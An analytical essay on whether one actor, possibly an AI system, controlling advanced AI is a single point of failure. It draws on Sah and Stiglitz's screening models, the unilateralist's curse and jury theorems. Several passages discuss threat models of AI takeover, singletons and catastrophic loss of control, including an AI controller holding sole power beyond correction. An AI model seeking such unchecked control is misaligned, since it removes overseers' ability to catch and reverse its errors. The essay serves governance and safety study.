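# Decision Errors under Centralized and Pluralistic Governance, and What They Imply for One Actor Controlling Advanced AI

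## The objection and the kinds of error it concerns

One objection to giving a single actor control of advanced AI is that the actor would be a single point of failure. Engineers use this term for a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail, and they look for such parts in power supplies, aircraft and computer networks so that they can duplicate them. The actor might be a company, a state, a small group of people or an AI system. Any of these will sometimes be wrong, and people who raise the objection worry that nobody else will be in a position to catch the mistake.

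The objection is part of a much older argument about centralized and pluralistic governance. Under centralized governance, one person or a small group makes the decisions that bind everyone, and no other body can overrule them. Under pluralistic governance, several independent bodies can each make or refuse decisions, and can criticize or replace one another. The economist Raaj Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, traced the dispute back to Plato, who ranked aristocracy first among political systems and democracy fourth, ahead only of tyranny. Sah also remarked that the role of human error in this dispute seemed to have gone unstudied. Economists, political scientists and historians have produced a fair amount of relevant evidence, but nearly all of it concerns committees, famines, growth rates and wars, and very little concerns AI.

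### A part with a backup and a part without one

Suppose an operating room runs on the public grid, with a diesel generator in reserve. If each supply is down on one day in a hundred, independently of the other, both are down together on one day in ten thousand. But power from either supply reaches the room through a single switch, which has no backup and fails on one day in a thousand. The switch is ten times as reliable as either supply, yet it cuts power to the room ten times as often as the two supplies failing together. Adding a second switch would therefore prevent far more outages than adding a second generator.

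The arithmetic is wrong if the failures tend to coincide. If the grid connection and the generator are in the same basement, one flood can disable both. Human judges are even more likely to fail together. Sah discusses a theorem, named after Moore and Shannon, that a designer can build a completely reliable system from enough unreliable components. He doubts that organizations can do the same, because the theorem requires an infinite number of components and because people have to talk to one another, which distorts information and lets one person's mistake affect another's judgment.

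The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the phrase in a narrower, technical sense. Critical services such as banks and hospitals may come to rely on the same few AI models, so a fault in one model would affect many of them at once. This can happen even in a country with a free press and an independent judiciary, and buying from several suppliers might prevent it. The objection to a sole controller concerns whoever makes the decisions, so adding suppliers would not resolve it.

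### The argument and its advocates

Set out in full, the objection has four premises:

1. Any controller makes errors, however able and well-meaning.
2. If there is only one controller, its errors reach everyone.
3. Nobody else can detect those errors, refuse to go along with them, or reverse them.
4. Some errors with advanced AI are permanent.

It follows that a sole controller is likely, sooner or later, to make an error that harms everyone and that nobody can put right.

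The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the objection in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A bad state ruins one country, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." Besides a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that enforced itself everywhere would qualify. Bostrom did not oppose all singletons, because a good one could end arms races and other failures of coordination, which is the main argument for a single controller.

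*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, lists single points of failure among the dangers of letting one organization control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It adds that concentrating all the capability in one place attracts attackers and extortionists. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns of "brittle single points of failure" when a central authority errs, but it also proposes central oversight bodies with subpoena power, so it objects only to too much centralization. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety and has ties to Harvard and OpenAI, wrote in *All Watched Over* (2026) that "no one entity should be in charge", and he counted the AI itself among those entities.

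Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, fears a handful of companies or people will control AI and everyone else will lose their say. Two months later, The Information described a staff meeting at which Altman set out three ways of governing superintelligence. The Chinese business site Huxiu relayed the account in *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). The options were an international regulator modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the leading laboratories, and one company so far ahead that it could stop its rivals. Altman favored the regulator and opposed the dominant company, but also told staff that OpenAI could not afford to fall behind. As the head of a competing company, he has an obvious interest in the principle that no rival should dominate. His complaint,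 as Wheatley reports it, is mostly about people losing their say, which would be an objection even to a controller that never made a mistake.

### How well the premises hold up

The easiest premise to grant is that any controller makes errors. Sah gives ordinary reasons for this: people can extract only part of what matters from the data they have, taking longer may make a decision better but too late, and people have biases they cannot see. The natural reply is that an AI controller would make far fewer errors. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense to prefer them once the statistics show they are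 safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also spoken of many cases in which people will want to stay in charge, and the company says it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

A lower error rate weakens the objection but does not eliminate it. If each major decision has a probability *p* of an irreversible error, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one such error in *n* decisions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over a thousand decisions, that chance is 63 percent if *p* is one in a thousand, and still almost 10 percent if *p* is one in ten thousand. The comparison with cars also ignores how widely an error's effects spread, since one car's crash does not stop every other car.

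How far a controller's errors reach depends on how complete its control is. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western development of AGI into one project. The merged project would not be a singleton, because China would still have its own project.

The objection depends mostly on the premise that nobody else can detect, refuse or reverse the error. Bostrom lists what limits the damage when one state among many fails: competitors overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, some of its people leave, foreign technology seeps in, and a flourishing society elsewhere gives reformers a model. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, but they are all external. A world republic with courts and elections could catch many of its own mistakes, and Bostrom allows that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within itself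 to reduce the hazard. Forethought is doubtful about internal checks because a single project would maintain them as a matter of policy, not to survive competition, and so could drop them more easily. This is a judgment rather than a finding, and Forethought describes its best guess that centralizing is probably net bad as very uncertain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available correction mechanisms would fail.

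Permanence can mean two things. The first is that the controller's position is permanent. Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton perpetually stable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes power concentrated through AI infrastructure as nearly impossible to reverse once established, citing five companies that control the main models. That description seems too strong, because a year later, by Wheatley's account, Chinese companies were giving away models close to the best American ones. Still, if a controller could not be displaced, even its minor mistakes would last until it noticed them itself.

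An act may also be permanent. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. An error of that kind cannot be corrected later, so the only useful check is someone able to refuse beforehand. Christiano is also describing an industry of competing companies. If any one of ten developers can take an irreversible step alone, the world has ten single points of failure, and pluralism may be more dangerous than centralized control.

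### Deciding, reporting and correcting

One actor can hold any of three powers without holding the others: the power to decide, the power to report what is happening, and the power to correct or remove the decider. A prime minister with a large majority decides almost alone, but newspapers report the results and voters can remove the government. A ruling committee may settle everything by vote and still censor the press. The objection applies fully only where one actor holds all three powers, because that actor's errors affect everyone it governs and its control over reporting and correction keeps others from catching them.

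In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried to fire Altman, the chief executive. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, called the governance structure an abject failure because five unaccountable people had acted on secret information and refused to explain themselves (Fortune, 2023). The power to remove the chief executive was separate from the power to run the company, but very few people held it. Because the board gave no reasons, outsiders could not tell whether trying to remove him was itself a mistake. Christiano, who joined the board in September 2026 to serve on its safety committee, wants the rest of the world to judge every AI developer by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. Forethought argues that a single project would make this harder, because fewer people outside it would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice.

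Sah models the choice of successors, which is a slow form of correction. Some managers are good at picking able successors and others are bad at it, and nobody can fully tell them apart in advance. When a few managers fill most of the posts, the quality of the whole group varies more, because each manager's good or bad judgment affects more posts. This variation can also lower average performance. Suppose a firm with two managers earns 0 with no good manager, 10 with one and 15 with two. If it always has one good manager, it earns 10. If it has two half of the time and none the other half, it averages 7.5.

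### Error, malice and indifference

An error of commission is accepting a project or policy that should have been rejected, such as releasing an AI model that helps people build biological weapons. An error of omission is rejecting, or failing to take up, one that should have been accepted, such as shelving a model that would have found a cure for a disease. Omissions are harder to see afterwards because they cause no visible damage. Under a sole controller, nobody else can reconsider a rejected idea. Where many bodies can act on their own, another may take it up, whether it is good or bad. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human fallibility and economic organization*, modeled how different organizations combine individual errors.

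The objection concerns error, as distinct from deliberate harm or indifference. As a rough test, a controller who had made an error would want to undo it on learning the truth, while a malicious one would have intended the result and an indifferent one would not care. The objection therefore applies even to a controller with the best intentions, who could still be badly wrong. Barak credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances, not to presidents who were all saints or geniuses. Evidence that unchecked rulers are often cruel is a reason to fear concentrated power, but it does not bear directly on this objection.

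Real cases are rarely this clear-cut. A ruler who does not care how many people starve has little reason to demand honest figures, so the ruler's indifference leads to ignorance and then to errors. A controller may also be sincerely wrong about what is worth wanting, and no new fact would change its mind. The Foresight post calls this "value lock-in" when it lasts. By the test above, it is not clearly an error, though the people living under it might well call it one.

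### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has had sole control of advanced AI, so the evidence has to come from models, experiments on groups, and comparisons between states. The comparisons have several weaknesses.

Regimes are not assigned at random, so autocracies and democracies also differ in wealth, neighbors and history, any of which may explain a difference in results. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure. Causation can also run the other way, as when a famine or a lost war brings down the government that presided over it. Finally, a government that monopolizes decisions usually also controls the newspapers and bars the opposition, so comparing regimes rarely shows which of these caused the harm.

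Autocracies hide data. A ruler who controls the statistical office can understate deaths and overstate harvests, while a free press publicizes a democracy's blunders. Studies that rely on official figures therefore tend to make centralized rule look better than it is.

Writers choose the famous disasters of autocracy because they were disasters, so a list of them can't show whether autocracies are more prone to disaster. That would also require counting the autocracies in which nothing terrible happened and the disasters under pluralistic governments. Admirers of strong government select their cases too. Sah notes that people cited South Korea, Singapore and Indonesia as proof that central authority speeds development, when the vast majority of developing countries had been highly centralized over the same four decades and most had done poorly. He describes this as a broad pattern and doesn't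 give a count.

Every autocracy on record had neighbors. Its people could sometimes flee, its rivals could overtake it, and its reformers could cite other countries as examples. If those outside checks did much to limit autocracies' errors, history understates how badly a singleton, which would have no neighbors, could go wrong. On the other hand, past rulers had only human officials to keep them informed, and a controller with advanced AI might be better informed than any of them.

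## How the arrangement of approvals changes which errors get through

Even a very well-informed controller would approve some bad projects and reject some good ones. The number of each error depends on how well the controller judges and on whether anyone else has to agree. In several papers in the 1980s, Sah and his fellow economist Joseph Stiglitz worked out how requiring agreement changes these numbers. They started from a very simple model of an organization, in which people only accept or reject projects, such as investments, government policies or new products.

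### Screens in series, in parallel and in committee

Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, called each person or office that judges a project a "screen." A screen makes mistakes, but it approves good projects more often than bad ones. Suppose it approves 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones. Rejecting the other 20 percent of good projects is an error of omission, and approving the 30 percent of bad ones is an error of commission.

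In a hierarchy, a lower office passes the projects it approves to a higher one, and a project goes ahead only if both approve. If each office approves 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent, then 64 percent of good projects (0.8 × 0.8) and 9 percent of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3) go ahead.

In a polyarchy, the screens work in parallel, so a project fails only if both reject it. The pair therefore accepts 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96 percent of good projects and 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51 percent of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz had in mind a market economy, where a second firm may take up an idea that the first one rejected, and contrasted it with a single agency whose refusal is final.

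Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to a committee of *n* members that accepts a project when at least *k* of them approve. If each member approves with probability *p*, the committee accepts with probability

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways of choosing *j* members out of *n*. A hierarchy has the same acceptance rule as a committee with *k* = *n*, and a polyarchy the same as one with *k* = 1. With three members and two approvals required, the committee accepts 89.6 percent of good projects and 21.6 percent of bad ones. That is better than one screen on both counts, whereas the pairs in series and in parallel each reduce one kind of error by making more of the other.

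The table compares the rules by their expected total score on 100 projects, half of them good. Each good project that goes ahead adds 1 to the total, and each bad one that goes ahead subtracts 1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

| Rule | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Total if a bad project costs 1 | Total if a bad project costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 80% | 30% | 25 | −110 |
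| Two in series | 64% | 9% | 27.5 | −13 |
| Two in parallel | 96% | 51% | 22.5 | −207 |
| Two out of three | 89.6% | 21.6% | 34 | −63.2 |
| All three | 51.2% | 2.7% | 24.3 | 12.1 |

When gains and losses are equal, requiring two approvals out of three does best. When a bad project loses ten times what a good one gains, requiring all three approvals is the only one of these rules with a positive value, and it rejects almost half of the good projects. The other four rules do worse than rejecting every project, which would have a value of zero.

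In the equal case, series does slightly better than parallel because of the particular approval rates used. Sah and Stiglitz showed that when half the projects are good and the stakes are equal, two screens do better in parallel whenever their approval rates for good and bad projects add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 1.1. Two stricter screens that approved 60 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones would earn 24 in parallel and 16 in series. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favor polyarchy were more plausible, but they were comparing economic systems, in which a failed project usually loses little more than the money put into it.

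### How many approvals to require

In the table, the right number of approvals appears to rise with the cost of a bad project. Sah gives an exact formula for this number, which is easiest to derive by treating each vote as evidence. The screen in the example is *t* = 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.67 times as likely to approve a good project as a bad one, and *r* = 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 times as likely to reject it. A split of *k* approvals and *n* − *k* rejections is therefore *t*^*k* × *r*^(*n* − *k*) times as likely for a good project as for a bad one.

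Accepting the project pays if that number is larger than β, which measures how much is at stake in bad projects compared with good ones. If α is the share of good projects, *z*₁ the gain from a good one and *z*₂ the loss from a bad one, then β = (1 − α)*z*₂ / (α*z*₁). Setting the two quantities equal and solving for the number of approvals gives

*K* = (ln β − *n* ln *r*) / ln(*t*/*r*).

The best *k* is the smallest whole number above *K*, as long as it lies between 1 and *n*. If *K* is a whole number, *K* and *K* + 1 do equally well. For three screens and equal stakes, β is 1 and *K* is about 1.68, so requiring two approvals is best. When a bad project costs ten times what a good one earns, β is 10 and *K* is about 2.71, so requiring all three is best. Both results match the table. With three screens, unanimity becomes the best rule once a bad project costs slightly more than twice what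 a good one earns.

This formula compares acceptance rules only with one another, not with rejecting everything, because Sah and Stiglitz assumed that some rule makes a profit. With two screens and β = 10, unanimity is the best acceptance rule but still loses 13. If a bad project cost 100 times what a good one earned, it would take five unanimous screens to produce any gain, and they would accept only a third of the good projects. At 1,000 times, it would take eight screens, and they would accept 17 percent.

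### Shared vetoes and shared initiative

When several bodies each hold a veto, nothing happens unless all of them agree, which reduces errors of commission but adds errors of omission. When each body can act alone, the reverse happens, because every additional body is another that could do the wrong thing. Both arrangements are pluralistic, so we can't judge how safe a system is from the number of independent decision-makers alone.

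A sole controller corresponds to the single screen in the first row of the table. No one else can block a bad project it approves or approve a good one it rejects. Whether this is worse than having several screens depends on how their approvals are arranged and on the payoffs. When a bad project loses ten times what a good one earns, the single screen loses 110. Two screens in series, where either can block a project, lose 13, while two in parallel, where either can approve a project alone, lose 207. Ten in parallel lose about 436, because 97 percent of bad projects are approved by at least one of them. When a good project earns ten times what a bad one loses, the order reverses, and two screens in parallel earn 454.5, one screen earns 385 and two in series earn 315.5.

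The model supports the objection to a sole controller when errors of commission are very harmful and the alternative gives others a real veto, or when missed opportunities are very harmful and the alternative lets others pursue them. It does not support replacing one cautious controller with many actors who can each do something disastrous.

Sah and Stiglitz call their hierarchy centralized, which can mislead, because every level of it can stop a project. A ruler with ministers is a hierarchy in their sense only if the ministers can reject a project and the ruler cannot overrule them. Ministers whom the ruler can overrule are advisers, who may improve the ruler's judgment but do not add a screen. Subordinates can still block proposals from below, so those proposals may have to pass many screens while the ruler's own pass only one.

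Sah suspected that a long chain of vetoes would be especially likely to block unfamiliar ideas, because they are hard to explain and judge. Nearly all the major office-equipment companies, with the exception of Xerox, failed to see a market for photocopying. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on how to price options before one of them accepted it. If there had been only one company or one journal, these ideas might have gone no further. The examples show how a second chance can help, but Sah picked them because the ideas turned out well. He does not count the bad ideas that a second firm or journal took up after the first had sensibly refused them.

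### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines cases where many people mean well and any one of them can act alone. Each person estimates an action's value to everyone and acts if the estimate is positive. Because estimates vary, the person most likely to act is the one who has overestimated the value most. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

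If each of *N* actors has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be beneficial, the probability that at least one of them acts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten actors each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The same formula applies to one controller making many decisions. Bostrom and colleagues derive *p*, each actor's chance of error, from how far people misjudge an action's value. If the true value is −1 and estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16 percent chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one thinks so is about half.

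One of their historical cases is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century there were virtually no rabbits in the wild there, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, thinking they would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The danger with AI could take a similar form. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a single person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards.

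When several parties each hold a veto, one party's mistake can block a beneficial agreement. If each of ten parties has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking the agreement harmful, there is a 40 percent chance that it fails. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They acknowledge that some of those vetoes reflect national interests rather than mistaken estimates of the common good.

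### Remedies and replies

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe several ways to do this.

The most obvious way to reduce errors is for participants to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. This can be slow, and it is impossible if the participants do not know who the others are or if the dispute is about whether to reveal the information. They may also still disagree afterward.

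Another remedy is for each person to discount a favorable estimate. A person's decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, and in that case everyone else probably judged the action harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two actors should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. They doubt that people can do such calculations in practice.

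The last remedy is to keep one's own opinion but defer to a law, a custom or a vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, without anyone needing sole control of the field. They agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

Bostrom and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of a norm under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. This removes the curse, since the group is now no more likely to act wrongly than one person is, and in their simulations it does nearly as well as the elaborate discounting. But nothing checks the tallest person's mistakes. The case for a single controller has the same strength and weakness. In the example with ten actors, giving the decision to one of them reduces the risk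 from 40 percent to 5 percent. Letting all ten vote reduces it further only if enough approvals are required. With two, the risk is 8.6 percent, which is worse than with a single decider. With three it falls to about 1 percent, and with a majority of six to roughly three in a million. The last figure depends heavily on the ten people's errors being independent.

Voting also works only if the losers comply. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each alter the climate, one of which intends to go ahead whatever the others decide, and ask whether that nation should have a vote. A more practical problem is how the other four would stop it. Enforcing a veto against an actor that can proceed alone requires enough power to restrain it, and whoever holds that power could become a single controller.

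One reply to the paper is that the curse affects only naive people. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers fifteen researchers deciding independently whether to write a risky paper, each with a 75 percent chance of correctly judging whether it would do good. If it would do harm and they all follow their own impressions, there is a 99 percent chance that somebody writes it. Rational researchers would treat other people's silence as evidence that the paper is harmful, but if they all stayed silent for that reason, their silence would no longer be evidence. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the solution is for each researcher with a favorable impression to write the paper with a probability of about 15 percent. By the post's formulas, this reduces the chance that somebody writes a harmful paper to 43 percent, but gives an 18 percent chance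 that nobody writes a beneficial one. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another post on the forum, argues in reply that unilateral action has mostly been good, citing Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. It adds that people are already under heavy pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues had raised the historical objection themselves. They answered that successes may be easier to remember, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference. The list of heroes is also selective, as a list of famous disasters would be, because it leaves out everyone who acted alone and did harm. Petrov is an odd choice because his case supports shared vetoes. In 1983 he treated a warning of an American missile attack as a false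 alarm, so he was a screen in series who said no.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the mathematics but thought that institutions often keep the problem under control. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. In the screening model, this means one screen can be lax if others follow it. Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he considered future AI an example of all three.

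### Tests on real decisions

Testing the model is difficult because organizations rarely keep a record of the good projects they turned down. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) avoids this problem by using data on mutual funds, which have to disclose their holdings. A researcher can therefore see which stocks a fund bought, which it passed over, and how both performed afterwards. Csaszar analyzed 153,457 purchases by 609 American funds over ten quarters, from late 2004 to early 2007. He used descriptions from Morningstar, an investment research firm, to sort the funds into three groups: 324 with one manager, 233 whose managers decided together, and 52 whose managers each ran part of the portfolio independently.

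Csaszar counted a purchase as an error of commission if the stock did worse in the next quarter than the average of the stocks the fund could have bought. Passing over a stock that did at least as well as the average was an error of omission. Since some funds face harder choices than others, he compared each fund's errors with those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same set of stocks and expressed the result in standard deviations.

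The results were in the direction Sah and Stiglitz predicted. Funds with independent managers bought an average of 26.1 stocks a quarter, against 15.9 for funds that decided by consensus. After adjusting for fund size, risk and type of investment, Csaszar found that independent managers made fewer errors of omission, by about 0.16 standard deviations, and more errors of commission, by about 0.15. Funds with one manager fell in between, but their errors did not differ significantly from those of consensus funds.

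These effects are small. Structure and all the adjustments together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in either kind of error, which is perhaps unsurprising given how unpredictable the stock market is. The two kinds of error also offset each other almost exactly, so no structure did better overall. Funds rarely changed structure during the period, so Csaszar could not compare the same fund before and after a change. When Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they worked together, he assumed they decided by consensus. The study is good evidence that the trade-off exists in real organizations, but it shows no general advantage for a group over a single manager in a setting where missing a dollar of gain costs as much as losing one.

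Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested how to set voting thresholds when one kind of error is worse than the other. They had 28 language models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to tricky questions, producing 174,384 votes. They estimated the models' error rates on half of the items and used them to choose thresholds for the other half. Choosing the threshold according to the relative seriousness of false acceptances and false rejections reduced the average loss by about 13 percent compared with a simple majority vote. Also allowing for the models' tendency to make the same mistakes brought the reduction to almost 16 percent. The best threshold became stricter as false acceptances were weighted more heavily, as Sah's formula implies.

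### What the model assumes

The multiplication in the worked example is valid only if the screens' errors are independent. If three screens always made the same mistakes, requiring all three to approve would still let through 30 percent of bad projects, the same share as one screen.

The model also assumes that screens vote honestly, each following its own judgment and judging the same way whatever the rule. Sah and Stiglitz defended this by showing that, under certain conditions, members who share the organization's goals do better to follow their own judgment than to vote against it. They set aside members who approve everything regardless of their judgment, arguing that an organization that coordinated its members' votes would do better with a smaller committee. But a member of an existing committee that requires unanimity can have a reason to approve despite doubts. The member's vote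 changes the outcome only if everyone else approves, and their approval is evidence that the project is good. In the worked example with equal stakes, two approvals outweigh one member's doubts, so a doubtful third member should approve. If a bad project costs ten times what a good one earns, the third member should vote no despite the two approvals. In this example, at least, members have a reason to vote against their own judgment only where unanimity was the wrong rule to begin with.

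Piezunka and Schilke (2023) argue in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* that a voting threshold not only combines votes but also changes how people vote. In their experiment, participants playing partners in a venture capital firm were less inclined to vote for an investment when it needed fewer votes. The paper also describes a real firm, Draper Fisher Jurvetson, which was missing promising companies and decided that one partner's approval would be enough. The partners became much more reluctant to vote yes, and the change did not have its intended effect. People who can act alone may therefore be more careful than the formula for the curse assumes.

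Requiring more votes can make people less careful. Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021), in *Moral transgressions by groups*, had groups of three vote on whether to do something morally wrong. The more votes it took, the more often people voted for it, even when their own vote was decisive, and Feess and colleagues attribute this partly to the sharing of guilt. Suppose each screen in the example approved 90 percent of good projects and 50 percent of bad ones because it was one of three. Unanimity would then let through 12.5 percent of bad projects instead of 2.7 percent. With bad projects costing ten times what good ones earn, the gain of 12 would become a loss of about 26, which is still much smaller than the single screen's loss of 110.

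Finally, the table leaves out the effort and time that evaluation takes. A committee of three makes three evaluations of every project, while three screens in series average only about 1.9 in the worked example, because a project that fails one screen never reaches the next. But the committee can vote all at once, while the screens must work in turn. Sah and Stiglitz note that if delay is costly, it hurts a hierarchy most. The table also assigns every rejection a value of zero, so it doesn't cover cases where doing nothing is dangerous, such as waiting for unanimous approval to shut down a system already causing harm.

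The loss from a bad project also depends on what happens after approval. If a project causes a loss of 10 when left to run but only 1 when someone stops it early, reliable early correction reduces β from 10 to 1, and the best rule for three screens changes from unanimity to two out of three.

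## When many judges do better than one

The acceptance rules in the last section combine the members' judgments. How much a group gains from adding members depends on how accurate those judgments are and how often they are wrong at the same time.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. One answer is correct, each judge has the same probability *p* of choosing it, and the judges' errors are independent. If *p* is above one half, then by Condorcet's theorem larger groups are right more often than smaller ones (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

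If three judges are each independently right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. A majority of eleven such judges is right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time.

If the judges do worse than chance, the theorem implies that adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. When each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 percent of the time, a majority of eleven about 25 percent and a majority of 101 about 2 percent. On questions that most people get wrong, a single judge is therefore more likely to be right than a majority vote.

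Groups can also do worse than one person when their members differ in skill. If an expert who is right 80 percent of the time decides by majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60 percent of the time, the group is right only 74.4 percent of the time. Without the expert, it would take seventeen such colleagues to match the expert's accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes unequal competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups judge better. Unequal competence is also an obvious argument for rule by a capable few. The philosopher David Estlund replies that some people do judge better than others, but that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. Anyone who sought sole control of advanced AI by claiming superior judgment would have the same difficulty proving it, and a good record on ordinary decisions might be a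 poor guide to how well they would make unprecedented ones.

### Judges who rely on the same evidence

A secret ballot stops judges from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, and a witness who lies convincingly will mislead most of them.

Suppose the evidence is sound in three cases out of four and misleading in the fourth. Each judge is right 70 percent of the time when the evidence is sound and 30 percent when it is misleading, which makes 60 percent overall. A majority of 101 judges will almost always be right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it will be right about 75 percent of the time, instead of the 98 percent it would reach if the judges erred independently. More judges cannot raise that figure,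 though better evidence could. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) proved a general theorem of this kind, in which large groups remain fallible but still do better than small ones.

This limits how well voting can protect against error where the government also controls the news, because a million voters who read the same false harvest figures are not much better protected than one.

### Averaging estimates

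Many decisions depend on a number, such as how much grain a province has left. If several people estimate it, the squared error of their average equals their average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. To prove this, call the true value θ, each estimate *x*ᵢ and the average of the estimates *m*. Each person's error is the sum of two parts:

*x*ᵢ − θ = (*x*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − θ).

Squaring both sides gives

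(*x*ᵢ − θ)² = (*x*ᵢ − *m*)² + 2(*x*ᵢ − *m*)(*m* − θ) + (*m* − θ)².

Now average over all the people. The middle term disappears, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. What remains is

(*m* − θ)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − θ)² − average of (*x*ᵢ − *m*)².

If the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 140, their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. Their mean guess is 110, and the variance around it is (900 + 0 + 900)/3 = 600. The mean guess misses by 10, so its squared error is 100, which equals the average squared error minus the variance (700 − 600).

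So the squared error of a group's average estimate is never larger than the average squared error of its members' estimates. But it can easily be larger than the best member's squared error. If the person who guessed 110 had guessed 100, that person would have been exactly right and the group's average would have been off by almost 7.

The identity also does not mean that more varied guesses make a group more accurate. If the third person had guessed 200 instead of 140, the variance would have risen from 600 to 2,600, but the average squared error would have risen more, from 700 to 3,500, so the group's squared error would have risen from 100 to 900. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) makes the related point that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the identity, since a group of perfect estimators is always right but a very diverse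 group may be far off.

### What correlated errors cost

Suppose *N* judges make errors that average zero, each with variance *s*², and that the correlation between any two judges' errors is *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors has *N* terms equal to *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) terms equal to *rs*², one for each ordered pair of judges. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of their average:

[*Ns*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*rs*²] / *N*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*).

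With 100 judges and *r* = 0.2, this is 0.208*s*², about what five independent judges would achieve. Ten judges with the same correlation are worth 3.6 independent ones, so the other ninety add little, and no number of judges could be worth more than 1/*r* = 5. Reducing the correlation helps much more. Ten judges with *r* = 0.1 are worth 5.3 independent ones, more than the hundred judges with *r* = 0.2.

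The formula covers only errors that average out to zero. If everyone tends to guess 20 too high, the average will be 20 too high, no matter how many people guess.

### Hong and Page's theorem

Because correlated errors reduce a group's accuracy so much, a group might do well to include less able members who make different mistakes. Hong and Page (2004) went further in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, arguing that a randomly chosen group can beat a group of the best individuals. Their argument concerns functional diversity, which is variety in how people represent a problem and search for solutions, rather than identity diversity, such as differences in race or gender. They warned that groups diverse in identity often have more conflict and less trust.

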